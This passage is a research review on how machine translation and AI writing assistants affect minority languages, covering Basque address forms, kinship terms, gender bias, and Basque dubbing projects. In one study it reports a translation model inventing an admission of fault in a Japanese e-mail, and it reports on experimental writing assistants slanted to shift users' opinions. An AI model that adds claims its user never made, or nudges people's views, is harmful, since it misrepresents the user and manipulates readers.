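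Translators' choices can also affect how later researchers understand a culture. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) discusses Yei Theodora Ozaki's English collection *Japanese Fairy Tales*, which is in Project Gutenberg, an online library that many folktale researchers use. Ozaki adapted the stories for Western readers, and some of them were not folktales. A researcher who used the book to compare Japanese folktales with those from elsewhere would partly be studying Ozaki's idea of what Western readers would enjoy.

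### A Basque verb by way of English

Basque has two main ways to address one person. Most speakers use only *zu*, which suits nearly anyone, while some also use the familiar *hi* with friends and siblings. Basque has no grammatical gender, but as Muguruza and Bereziartua, in *Revitalizing Basque informal address form hika*, explain, a speaker who uses *hi* has to mark the listener's gender in the verb. This applies even when the sentence is not about the listener:

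| What Amaia says | Whom she is talking to |
|---|---|
| *Amaia naiz* | Someone she calls *zu* |
| *Amaia nauk* | A man or boy she calls *hi* |
| *Amaia naun* | A woman or girl she calls *hi* |

All three mean "I am Amaia", and English has no other ordinary way to say it. Anyone who translates the English back into Basque has to guess which sentence Amaia used. The same problem arises when a Welsh drama is translated into Basque through English. Two brothers who call each other *ti* in Welsh say "you" in the English version, and the system translating into Basque will probably use *zu*, because most Basque text does.

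Many Basque viewers would find nothing wrong with that, since they say *zu* to their own brothers. But *hi* is already rare, especially the forms used to address women. Muguruza and Bereziartua describe efforts to revive those forms, which some women associate with confidence and sisterhood. They also describe a tendency to prefer the male forms. A system that used the male form *nauk* by default in unclear cases would also favor the male forms, even if no one had decided that it should.

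Spanish may be a better pivot because it distinguishes familiar *tú* from formal *usted*, but the social rules for these pronouns differ from those for Basque *hi* and *zu*, as Bereziartua and Muguruza note in a presentation. A Spanish child normally calls her mother *tú*, while a Basque child would traditionally say *zu*. A system that turned every *tú* into *hi* would have children address their mothers the way they address classmates. The rules also vary by dialect, and some eastern varieties have an intermediate form, *xu*, according to *Forms of address in Basque*.

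Developers know about the problem. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), about a translation project for 1,600 languages, points out that English "you" doesn't show the listener's gender, the level of formality, or how many people the speaker is addressing. For Mískito and K'iche', two Indigenous languages of Central America, the project's translators can translate from Spanish instead.

*Pivot Language for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2025) used Hindi as a pivot, or intermediate language, between English and Nepali because Hindi had more varied text in common with both. Nearly all of the paper's 569,000 English-Nepali sentence pairs came from the manuals of the Linux operating system. Hindi, like Nepali, has several levels of "you", so it could in principle keep distinctions that English drops. No published study appears to have measured how much politeness, or any other expression of values, is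 lost in translating through a pivot.

### Uncles, brothers and grandmothers

Family words are easier to test, because a translation either names the right relative or doesn't. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) catalogues words for relatives in 699 languages and records 37,370 cases in which a language has no word for a relationship that other languages name. Northern Saami, for example, has *eahki* for a father's elder brother, *čeahci* for a father's younger brother and *eanu* for a mother's brother, all of whom are "uncle" in English.

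Hindi makes the same distinctions, with *tau*, *chacha* and *mama*. Translating from Northern Saami into Hindi through English would therefore lose information that the source contains and Hindi needs. These words often carry expectations about who owes respect or help to whom, so a wrong one can change those expectations as well as the facts.

Khishigsuren and colleagues also tried the sentence "My brother is three years younger than me" in Google Translate in December 2021. In the Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian translations, the speaker's *elder* brother was three years younger. The Korean one also implied that the speaker was male. The common Hungarian word for "sibling", *testvér*, would have lost a little information without adding anything false. Google's system has changed a great deal since then, but any system that translates "brother" into one of these languages still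 has to find out, or guess, whether an elder or younger brother is meant.

Newer models still have trouble with such words. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked five models that anyone can download to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The English instructions named the relative exactly, such as "father's elder brother". The best model, GLM-5.1, used a correct term 72% of the time, and the worst, Llama-3.3-70B, 24%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B chose the right term from a list of four in 91% of cases but wrote it in only 36%.

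Part of the gap between choosing and writing comes from the test. The wrong options were not especially plausible, and the scoring program counted a greeting as wrong if it used a regional form missing from the researchers' list. But the Hindi errors were concentrated on the mother's side of the family. Across five pairs of relatives, the models were on average 43 points more accurate for the father's side. GPT-OSS-120B called a maternal grandmother *dadi*, the word for a father's mother. In Tamil, where four of the five pairs use one word for both relatives, the difference was 9 points, which gives an idea of how large a difference chance can produce. The Korean difference was only 4 points, so the problem is limited to particular languages and models.

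A system that gives a mother's relatives the names of a father's relatives makes the father's family the default. Something similar could happen in Northern Saami if a model had seen *eahki* more often than *eanu*, but nobody seems to have tested this. Hindi, Tamil and Korean each have tens of millions of speakers and far more text than Northern Saami.

### When the system has to choose a gender

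The clearest case of a system adding gender that the source text leaves out comes from Basque. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) adapted an English test into 1,827 Basque sentences. Each mentions at least one occupation without showing whether the person is a man or a woman. Spanish and French usually require a choice, such as *el cajero* or *la cajera* for a cashier. The researchers had 15 systems translate the sentences, including GPT-5, Google Translate and the Basque Government's own translator, and compared the genders in the translations with the share of men and women in each job in the Basque Country.

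All the systems favoured masculine forms. In the Basque data, 96.5% of housekeepers are women, yet masculine translations of the word were over 20 times as common as the share of men would predict. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems mostly translated with feminine forms. The systems did use feminine forms somewhat more often for jobs that more women hold. This correlation was strongest for GPT-5, at 0.49 in Spanish, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Latxa 70B, which had extra training on Basque text, reached 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the Llama model it was built on.

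How far this counts as a change in values is debatable. Masculine is the default in Spanish and French grammar, and a human translating a single sentence without context might use it too. Matching employment statistics is also an odd goal, since the housekeeper in a particular story may well be a man. But when a Basque writer leaves a character's gender open, the Spanish version specifies it, usually as masculine. *Translate With Care* (2025) tested the same kind of choice in 3,950 cases translated into English from six other languages without grammatical gender, including Finnish and Turkish, and all the systems struggled.

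Translation into Basque has the opposite effect. "She is a doctor" becomes *medikua da*, which could equally be about a man, and translating that back into Spanish would probably produce a male doctor. Murillo and colleagues also compared masculine and feminine versions of the same Spanish or English sentences. The quality of the Basque translations hardly differed, but the comparison doesn't show whether a reader can still tell if the sentence is about a man or a woman.

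A translation can lose a person's gender even when the target language marks gender. In Hindi, "she said" can be correctly translated as *vah boli*, which shows that the speaker is a woman, or as *usne kaha*, which could equally mean "he said". *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) examines this kind of loss and proposes that if a source text makes a person's identity clear, readers should be able to recover it from the translation.

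### Moral arguments in Polish

The most encouraging result on moral content comes from *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski 2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish, for about $200. People had already labelled each English post for five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a post that tells people to respect their elders is about authority. Many posts had no moral label.

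Skórski first used LaBSE to measure how close each translation was to its original. Like Wu and Piper's software, LaBSE turns sentences into lists of numbers. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way. The translations averaged 0.89, while unrelated sentences score about 0.30.

Skórski then trained simple classifiers, programs that predict a label from those numbers, on the English posts and on the Polish ones. The measure of success was AUROC. For care, this is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random post that people labelled as being about care than to a random post that they didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

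| Moral concern | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

For care on Reddit, the Polish classifier would put about 7 fewer pairs in 1,000 in the right order. No gap in these combined figures exceeded 0.02, but the gap for authority reached 0.047 on posts about the slogan "All Lives Matter".

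The translations kept most of the cues that a program needs to tell moral posts from other posts, but Polish readers may not find the same morals in them. If the system had translated every call to *respect* one's elders as a call to *obey* them, a classifier trained on the Polish posts would learn to link obeying with authority. Its score would hardly change, but Polish readers would get a harsher message. Skórski acknowledges that no Polish speakers relabelled the translated posts.

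Skórski attributes the larger gap for authority to differences in how Poles express authority rather than to translation errors. This explanation is hard to accept because the Polish posts are translations of English ones and so contain no Polish discussion of authority. Part of the gap might come from tone. In one example, the English writer asks whether it was wrong to have been "sleeping with" someone, and the Polish version uses a much cruder verb. Claude Sonnet checked samples of the translations and found no problems in 95% of them, but models are poor at detecting the kinds of errors they tend to make.

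The values that survived translation in this test were mostly those of American moral arguments translated into Polish. This is useful to researchers who study moral language in Polish. For a minority language, it could mean that arguments from the dominant culture keep their values in translation. Nobody appears to have run the same test from a minority language into English. Polish also has tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text, so the result may not hold for minority languages.

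*PerCul* (2025) tests how well models answer questions about short Persian stories that depend on local customs. Translating the stories into English made the best models 6.6% to 14.5% less accurate, even though they had learned mostly from English text. In nearly 19% of the samples, the translation was correct but lost the cultural meaning. In one story, a man picks up bread out of respect, because many Iranians would never leave it where people could step on it. "He picked up the bread" is an accurate translation, but an English reader may think he is only tidying up.

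### Novels with a wide range of cultures

*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces CanMT, a benchmark built from novels such as *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina* and *The Great Gatsby*, with professional translations for comparison. Each sentence in it contains something specific to a culture, such as a Chinese lute or a local custom. The benchmark covers 12 translation directions between English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, none of which is a minority language in this setting. Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated every translation from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including fidelity, naturalness and cultural adaptation.

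Grok-4.1 had the highest average score, 5.18, followed by GPT-4 with 5.14. Google Translate scored 4.50. The lowest score, 3.10, went to a version of NLLB-200, which Meta designed to support low-resource languages. The comparison puts NLLB-200 at a disadvantage, since it is much smaller than the leading models and the test used only languages that those models handle well. Still, people who speak smaller languages have often had to depend on systems like it.

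Place names and plants caused the fewest problems, and idioms and other symbolic language the most. Models that could pick the right translation of a term from a list did not always use it. When a model could do this for every cultural term in a sentence, it usually translated the sentence better, but some of its translations were still poor. Pardasani and Singh's models did much the same with family words.

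Yuan and colleagues also gave models two instructions, one to keep close to the meaning of the source and the other to write something natural for the new readers. With neither instruction, most models' translations were closer to those they wrote when told to keep to the source's meaning. Asking for natural text raised GPT-4o's naturalness score from 4.61 to 4.94 and lowered its fidelity score from 5.10 to 4.94.

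Foreignization, as Venuti meant it, is a deliberate choice to let readers notice another culture, which isn't quite the same as staying close to the source. The benchmark's standards are mixed on this. Yuan and colleagues prefer the translation that keeps the name of the Chinese lute, *pipa*, to one that turns it into a banjo. But for a Chinese saying about Cao Cao, a general who turns up as soon as anyone mentions him, they prefer "speak of the devil". They cite Venuti for the quality called cultural adaptation, yet replacing a Chinese general with a Christian devil is a good example of what he objected to. A system trained to score well on that quality could end up removing the source languages' proverbs from its translations.

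### What automatic scores miss

The usual automatic scores compare a translation with a reference written by a person. One of them, chrF, counts the short sequences of letters that the two share. *Amaia nauk* and *Amaia naiz* have most of their letters in common, so addressing a close friend as a stranger lowers the score very little, possibly less than a spelling mistake in a place name would.

Averages also hide rare forms. If 50 of the 1,000 lines in a Basque film script use *hi*, a system that always writes *zu* gets the form of address right 95% of the time without ever producing *hi*. LaBSE similarity has a related weakness, because its developers trained it to give sentences with the same meaning similar numbers. A polite refusal and a blunt one mean roughly the same thing, so a translation can score high despite a serious change in tone.

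Model judges don't fully solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano's ratings with those of professional bilinguals using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two raters rank translations in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. For cultural adaptation, τ was 0.39, which means that, leaving ties aside, they agreed on which of two translations was better about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.42, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what a good adaptation is. The model's agreement with the bilinguals fell to 0.36 when it had no professional translation to compare with.

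Oral literature in smaller languages may have no suitable reference text. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) compared texts by Claude Sonnet and Gemini with the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. The models' texts in regional languages scored as less faithful than their English ones. But the reference versions were themselves English translations, and the comparison software was trained mostly on English and other large languages. The researchers say this probably exaggerated the difference. The study covered only 54 texts and included no significance tests, so it shows how hard faithfulness is to measure but is weak evidence of how well these traditions survive.

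No published test appears to cover the translation of proverbs, folktales or songs both into and out of languages such as Saami, Quechua or Greenlandic. Such a test could use the Hindi paper's idea of recoverability instead of a general quality score. Researchers could show Basque speakers a translated conversation, then ask them and readers of the original whether the two characters are close friends, which is older, and whether one owes the other an apology. Differences in their answers would show what the translation had lost or added.

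### Telling the system who will read the translation

Some of these losses happen because the system doesn't know who is talking to whom. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) studied what happens when it does. Americans working at a large technology company wrote five e-mails from an employee to a supervisor, such as a request for more time and an apology for sending incorrect data. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, translated each into Japanese under three different prompts. Fifty native Japanese speakers rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7 without seeing the English.

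| Prompt | How the e-mail addresses the supervisor | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Translate" and nothing more | First name with a general honorific | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Also describes the sender and recipient and asks for a polite tone | Surname with a general honorific | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Also explains Japanese business etiquette | Surname with a job title | 5.83 | 5.64 |

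Most of the improvement in tone came from telling the model about the sender and the recipient. The further gain from the etiquette rules was too small to be statistically significant. Even the plain translation did fairly well, so the extra instructions only made acceptable e-mails slightly better. The test covered only five e-mails and one pair of languages, so the results may not apply to other kinds of text.

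The translations that readers preferred also changed what the writer had said. In the English request for more time, the writer needs two more days because a colleague's dashboard is out of date. Under the etiquette prompt, the Japanese version added the phrase "my failure to check properly". A Japanese employee might well write that out of politeness, but the American had not admitted this. Domestication is meant to make changes of this kind, and the raters couldn't object because they had no English version to compare with. An employee who couldn't read Japanese and signed the e-mail would have accepted blame without knowing it.

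A prompt can therefore supply a fact that the source language leaves out, such as whether the recipient is a supervisor, but it may also encourage the system to invent something. A prompt for a personal letter or a legal statement could sensibly ask for the right forms of address and forbid new apologies or reasons. For a folktale, it could ask the system to keep unfamiliar customs and explain them in a note, which would help with the Persian bread.

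Tenzer and colleagues expect a short description of the reader to work only for languages and cultures that are well represented in the model's training data. For other languages and cultures, they recommend detailed instructions or a better-trained model. Someone translating a film into Basque can specify that Amaia is talking to her brother and that the family uses *hi*. But the system still has to produce the right verb forms, and if its training data contained few of them, it may use *zu* anyway, or a form that nobody in the family would use.

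## Studies of people: how writers and speakers respond to AI

Writers who use AI can reject its suggestions, so a model's values reach their finished texts only through the suggestions they accept. Researchers have run several good experiments on this choice, though only in large languages. Speakers of a minority language also decide whether to use AI in that language at all, and there is much less evidence on that decision.

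### Indian essays with American suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person wrote four short texts in English: three about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an e-mail asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time as they typed, and they could press a key to accept a suggestion. The others wrote without suggestions.

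The researchers compared the texts by converting each one into 3,072 numbers and calculating cosine similarity, the measure Skórski used for the Polish translations. Without AI, texts by an Indian and an American on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48. When both writers used AI, the average was 0.54.

That rise could mean only that everyone was accepting the same stock phrases, so the researchers also compared texts written with AI to texts written without it by people from the other country. AI moved the Indians' texts towards the Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' texts towards the Indians' unaided writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the significance tests overstate their certainty because they treated every pair of texts as independent evidence, although each text appears in dozens of pairs.

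In a second test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for texts written with AI. For the leave e-mails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time, since more Indians than Americans used AI, so the classifier could hardly tell who had written the AI-assisted e-mails. There were only 65 of these e-mails, but they didn't mention festivals or foods that could reveal the writer's nationality, so the lost differences were mostly in how Indians and Americans wrote.

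The Indian writers mostly resisted the model's crudest suggestions. The first festival it suggested was always Christmas, but only 5 of the 36 Indians with AI wrote about Christmas, about the same share as the 3 of 24 without it. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and three Indians with AI chose sushi, which nobody chose without it. The descriptions changed more than the choices. One person writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. Another, who used AI, described Diwali as a time of "happiness and warmth", with sweets and gifts, which isn't false but leaves out the religious duty.

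These participants wrote in English, so the result applies to minority languages only by inference. Welsh speakers might reject more suggestions if the model's Welsh is noticeably poor, or accept more because many people who speak a minority language at home have had little practice writing it.

### E-mails in the writers' own languages

A newer experiment avoids the problem of writing in a second language, though neither of its languages is small. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three e-mails to a boss. The e-mails asked for a favour, disagreed with a decision or refused a task. Everyone wrote the first e-mail without AI. For the other two, they could request and edit an AI draft, which was direct for one e-mail and indirect and apologetic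 for the other.

The researchers counted phrases that soften a message, such as apologies and roundabout requests. Unaided, the Japanese used more of them than the Americans did. This is how much the number of such phrases per 100 words changed when people had a draft:

| Writers | With a direct draft | With an indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| Americans | −0.53 | +4.90 |

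Drafts in the other culture's style had a large effect on the writers, while drafts in their own culture's style had little. The Americans became more deferential and the Japanese became blunter, so the effect doesn't depend on the model being Western.

The writers' own habits may not have changed. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the finished e-mails came from the draft, so the table mostly shows how far each draft was from what people would have written. The researchers had also picked the pairs of drafts that contrasted most. Everyday drafts may be closer to what people would write, because all three models that produced the drafts wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English. A model trained on few real e-mails in Basque would have less information about how people write them.

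Of the Japanese participants, 97% asked for a draft both times, compared with 64% of the Americans. The main analysis included only people who asked both times. One American who declined said that writing unaided "feels more genuine". If speakers of a minority language feel that way about writing to family, a draft may influence that writing less than it would a letter to the council.

### When suggestions change opinions

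In some experiments, AI writing assistants influenced people's opinions as well as their wording. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports on 2,582 people who wrote about public questions with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. A survey afterwards showed that their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

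Most participants didn't think that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed. Mor Naaman, who also worked on the Indian experiment, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before and after they wrote, and that "nothing helped".

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 people and 1,291 writing sessions with AI. Reading and evaluating suggestions became a central part of writing and replaced some of the work of coming up with ideas. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result. But because they were judging each suggestion, they had less occasion to ask what they would have said without it.

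Writing with AI can also give readers the wrong idea of a writer's opinion, even when that opinion hasn't changed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines this in five studies, in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from one of three leading models. In the main study, the researchers collected 2.9 million ratings of 10,008 paragraphs, then used the ratings to train models that steer the AI towards text that misrepresents the writer less.

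Weeber and colleagues showed that opinions taught to a model in English carry over into other languages. Together with the attitude experiments, this suggests that someone writing in Basque with an AI assistant could pick up opinions the model learned in English. Nobody appears to have tested this whole process in a minority language. The assistants in the attitude experiments were deliberately slanted, probably more strongly than ordinary products are. Basque writers also meet many of the same opinions in Spanish newspapers and on television, so a fair test would have to measure how much influence AI adds.

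### What speakers want from machine translation

Speakers of some very small languages welcome machine translation but don't want it for everything. For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023), Mager, Mager and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from the Americas, whose languages included Quechua, Aymara, Zapotec and Mixe, and interviewed two of them at length.

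A strong majority thought that machine translation would benefit their language. Some mentioned hospitals and government offices, and others said it would raise the language's status, the decisive factor in the Abrams–Strogatz model. Everyday talk was the most popular subject for translation, with 15 votes, followed by science and education, medicine and health, and culture and traditions, with 14 each.

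The participants' main worry was quality, especially with ideas that exist only in their own culture. One person feared that developers would find it unprofitable to support so many local varieties and would try to standardise the language. Only 12 of the 22 liked the idea of releasing an experimental system. One opponent said that learners "would learn in the wrong way".

Secrecy was another concern. Some respondents didn't want ceremonial matters or a healer's sacred songs translated, and a few thought machine translation could endanger the use of their languages in running the community. Mager and colleagues explain that some communities rely on the language barrier to keep decisions and strategies private at their assemblies. If outsiders could follow the assemblies through an app, these communities would lose one practical reason to hold them in their own language. Better translation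 could therefore reduce the language's use in this setting even if no speaker preferred the dominant language.

Religion was another subject that people did not want translated. It also affects the values in a system's training data, because the largest available text in many small languages is a Bible, often translated by missionaries. Mager and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the community of Zoquipan in western Mexico, mention a conflict that began there when Christians used a translation by the missionary organisation SIL. They advise developers not to train on the Bible without consulting the community. Without the Bible, some languages would have hardly any parallel text, so a developer would have to choose between building a working system and leaving out a source that some speakers see as an instrument of colonial rule.

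Respondents also disagreed about who should own the data. About 29% of the answers were for the community, 21% for the speakers who took part, and 17% for the outside researchers. One respondent's community still has trouble getting access to recordings that belong to academics and libraries.

Mager and colleagues recruited volunteers mostly through project websites, social media and personal contacts, so the answers come from people who already care a great deal about their language. For its No Language Left Behind project, which released a translation system for 200 languages in 2022, Meta interviewed 44 speakers of low-resource languages, but most were immigrants in the United States or Europe, and about a third worked in technology. Both sets of answers provide little evidence of whether or how a farmer who speaks Zapotec every day would use a translation app.

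Speakers of better-supported minority languages have already begun using machine translation. *When minoritized languages encounter MT* reports on a survey of language specialists and general users of Basque, and a discussion with professional translators and interpreters. Machine translation was becoming more popular among users of all backgrounds, and most attitudes were positive, but participants worried about its impact. The researchers noted that it could disrupt the language revival that Basque institutions had carefully planned.

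Journalists write much of the text that later trains the models. In *Perceptions on the use of AI in Basque journalism*, Pérez Dasilva, Peña Alonso and colleagues (2026) worked with the Basque Association of Journalists to study how the profession was adapting to tools like ChatGPT. A Catalan survey, *Ús i impacte de la intel·ligència artificial en el periodisme* (Grup de Treball d'Intel·ligència Artificial, 2026), asked media workers about their tasks, their trust in AI and the programs they used to generate text. The answers included ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Softcatalà, a volunteer organisation that makes free software in Catalan. The choice of program could affect the language, because a general chatbot probably brings in more Spanish habits than a tool made for Catalan would.

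### Which language people use with chatbots

No published survey appears to have asked speakers of Basque, Catalan, Welsh or Icelandic which language they use with chatbots. The nearest evidence comes from the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a Creole language called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. The Creole has between 250,000 and 350,000 speakers. It is the main language at home, but only a very small minority of people in the Kingdom of the Netherlands speak it, and Dutch is still the language of administration.

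In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) asked 42 university students, nearly all from the two islands, which language they mainly used in different settings.

| Setting | Most common answer | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| With friends | Papiamentu/o | 83% |
| With family | Papiamentu/o | 74% |
| At university | Dutch | 60% |
| With AI systems | English | 67% |

English was these students' main language with AI, a new domain of use, but not in any of the other settings. That doesn't necessarily mean that Papiamentu has lost anything, because a student who asks a chatbot about statistics in English might otherwise have searched the web in English.

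The students also had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, first about university life and then about local food and culture. The researchers told students they could answer in any language. The chatbot opened in English, but the researchers had instructed it to reply in the language of the student's latest message. English dominated both conversations. The share of messages in Papiamentu/o or Spanish rose from 15% in the first to 24% in the second, but with so few students, chance could explain the difference.

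The topic may not be the reason for the rise either. Every student talked about university first, so by the second conversation they'd had time to find out that the chatbot could switch languages with them. Nearly all of the increase came from the 18 students who talked to GPT-5.5, and almost none from the 24 who talked to Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers did not assign the models at random, so the two groups may have been different kinds of students.

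Students who rated themselves as more familiar with AI switched languages less often, perhaps because experience had taught them to stay in English. This result comes from only 35 people, and the researchers had not planned to test it. They mention earlier work by Choi and colleagues, in which people avoided languages they didn't expect a system to handle. Such avoidance would be friction of the kind Chang described for Hakka, but it would come from people's expectations of the system and might continue after the system improves. For example, someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 because its Papiamentu was poor may not know that it has improved.

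In one exchange, a student wrote in Papiamentu that they liked hot dogs and cheese pastries, and the chatbot answered in Spanish. The student replied in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" But few of the language switches in the study began this way, and the students did not report feeling less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person.

The English opening may have mattered more than quality. Bilingual Catalans mostly switch to the language they are answered in, but a chatbot that always replies in the user's language would never trigger that switch. According to Ara, 48.7% of people in Catalonia say they always or often start conversations in Catalan, so a chatbot that waited for them to write first might receive a good deal of Catalan. Collins explains in *AI and the Welsh Language* that a chatbot that begins in Welsh and then continues only in English probably breaks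 Wales's official language standards.

Data on other online habits suggest that speakers will often choose the larger language even when AI works well in the smaller one. In Ikusiker's *Unibertsitateko panela* (2025), a survey of Basque university students, 72% said that the last thing they had watched or listened to online was in Spanish, 19% said English, and no more than 3% said Basque. But there is far more to watch in Spanish than in Basque. A shortage of content would not explain why students used Spanish with a good chatbot, since it could answer any question in Basque.

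Records of real conversations would be better than surveys, but they are hard to use for small languages. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) found 45 languages in a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, with over 70% of the conversations in English. These users were early adopters, and the study identified languages with a type of program that often doesn't cover small ones. Bush and colleagues found that a widely used tool had no category for Papiamentu/o, so they had a model label each message and corrected its mistakes by hand. A company that counted its users' languages with that tool would probably record Papiamentu as Spanish or Portuguese and conclude that nobody was using it.

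### An experiment that would test the friction argument

To find out whether poor AI makes people use a minority language less, researchers would have to vary only the AI's quality. They could recruit several hundred people who speak both Basque and Spanish and ask them beforehand which language they would rather use for particular tasks. Everyone would then have the same assistant on their phone for two or three months. Its Spanish would stay the same, but its Basque would come from a strong model in some weeks and a weaker one in others, in a random order for each person.

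Participants would do a few set tasks in both languages, such as writing a letter to the council or planning a family meal, so that the researchers could check that the weaker Basque was worse and that people noticed. The rest of the time, they would choose which language to use. If people wrote 40% of their own messages in Basque in the strong weeks and 30% in the weak ones, the ten-point difference would be the effect of quality. Because each person would be compared with themselves, differences in age, home town or fluency could not explain the result. Following Chang, the researchers would count switching away from Basque as harm only among people who had said they would rather use it.

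A simpler version would give each person one of the two models and record which language they chose for a single task. It would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 40%. Following the same people for weeks would normally require fewer participants, and it would also show whether the effect of starting with the weaker model lasts. If people who started with that model were still using Spanish after its Basque had improved, better technology alone would not be enough to return them to Basque.

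The researchers should also randomize the opening, using a greeting in Basque, a greeting in Spanish or an empty box. The Curaçao study can't separate the effect of its English greeting from the effect of quality, and changing a greeting is much easier than improving a model.

None of this would show whether people speak less Basque to each other. To find out, the app could occasionally ask users whom they would otherwise have turned to, and in which language. The chatbot replaces a conversation in Basque only when the user would otherwise have asked someone in Basque, whichever language the chatbot answers in.

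## Case reports: AI dubbing, public services and community-run systems

Researchers have not yet run an experiment like that, but broadcasters, governments and community organisations already use AI systems in Basque, Catalan, Welsh, Icelandic and Māori. Most accounts of these projects come from the people who run them, and many appeared before the public had used the systems much. An announcement is decent evidence of which languages a system covers and who pays for it, but weak evidence that the system works well.

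### Dubbing into Basque

In 2023 the Basque Government tested whether AI could dub Spanish programmes into Basque. Its public IT company, EJIE, ran the trial with an audiovisual arm of the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, which brought in the AI firm Etiqmedia. They dubbed three programmes from Movistar+, Telefónica's pay-television service. Panorama Audiovisual (2023), a trade magazine, reported the result for each.

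The children's cartoon worked best, with convincing voices and rhythm. In the drama series, the system translated the lines faithfully and cloned the main character's voice, but it missed the feeling of the dialogue, especially in short sentences. These seem most prone to trouble because the meaning of "Come on" or "Well?" depends almost entirely on tone, which the transcript loses. The system had the most problems with the reality documentary, where it mispronounced words and misunderstood the context.

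These are the companies' own assessments of one programme of each kind, with no ratings from viewers. But Telefónica hoped to sell such dubbing, so its admission that two of the three programmes fell short is fairly believable. Telefónica also recommended a final human check before release. Speech technology has improved a lot since 2023, so the result for drama may be out of date.

Telefónica was especially interested in old children's programmes, whose owners could never afford human dubbing into Basque. The dubbed programmes would still tell the stories that Spanish children already get.

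The Basque foundation Elhuyar (2025) has since added dubbing to its subtitling platform, Aditu. Users can upload a video and have it dubbed into Basque, Catalan, Galician, Spanish, French or English. Each speaker gets either one of Elhuyar's synthetic voices or an imitation of their own, and users can correct the result at every step. Elhuyar announced no quality figures.

Customers can use Aditu to translate content into or out of Basque. A Basque school could use it to show a French documentary in Basque, and a Basque company could use it to publish everything in Spanish and English as well. How well users can check the output depends on how well they know the language. A museum in Madrid could make a Basque version of its welcome video without having any staff who could notice the mistakes.

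### Subtitling Basque for the neighbours

Goiena and Ttipi-Ttapa are local media organisations that work only in Basque, Goiena in the Debagoiena valley in Gipuzkoa and Ttipi-Ttapa in northern Navarre. Orai, an AI centre founded by Elhuyar, developed Aditu's technology. On 1 December, it announced a platform that transcribes the two organisations' videos and subtitles them in Catalan, Spanish, Galician, English, Chinese and Arabic (Orai, 2026). Goiena will use the subtitles on its daily local programme and a video podcast. European funds paid for the project.

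The Chinese and Arabic subtitles are for immigrants in the two areas. Goiena's director, Iban Arantzabal, said these immigrants don't normally follow local media. He also said that Goiena would continue to create everything in Basque, and that the full content would always be in Basque.

Hardly any sentences exist in both Basque and Chinese or in both Basque and Arabic, so Orai generated over 20 million artificial training examples for each language pair. General translation systems also invented or misspelled the names of local towns, people and organisations. Orai trained its models on Basque subjects to reduce these errors and reports a marked improvement, but gives no figures. Journalists can correct the transcript and subtitles before exporting them, but presumably few can read Chinese or Arabic, so mistakes in those subtitles are the least likely to be corrected.

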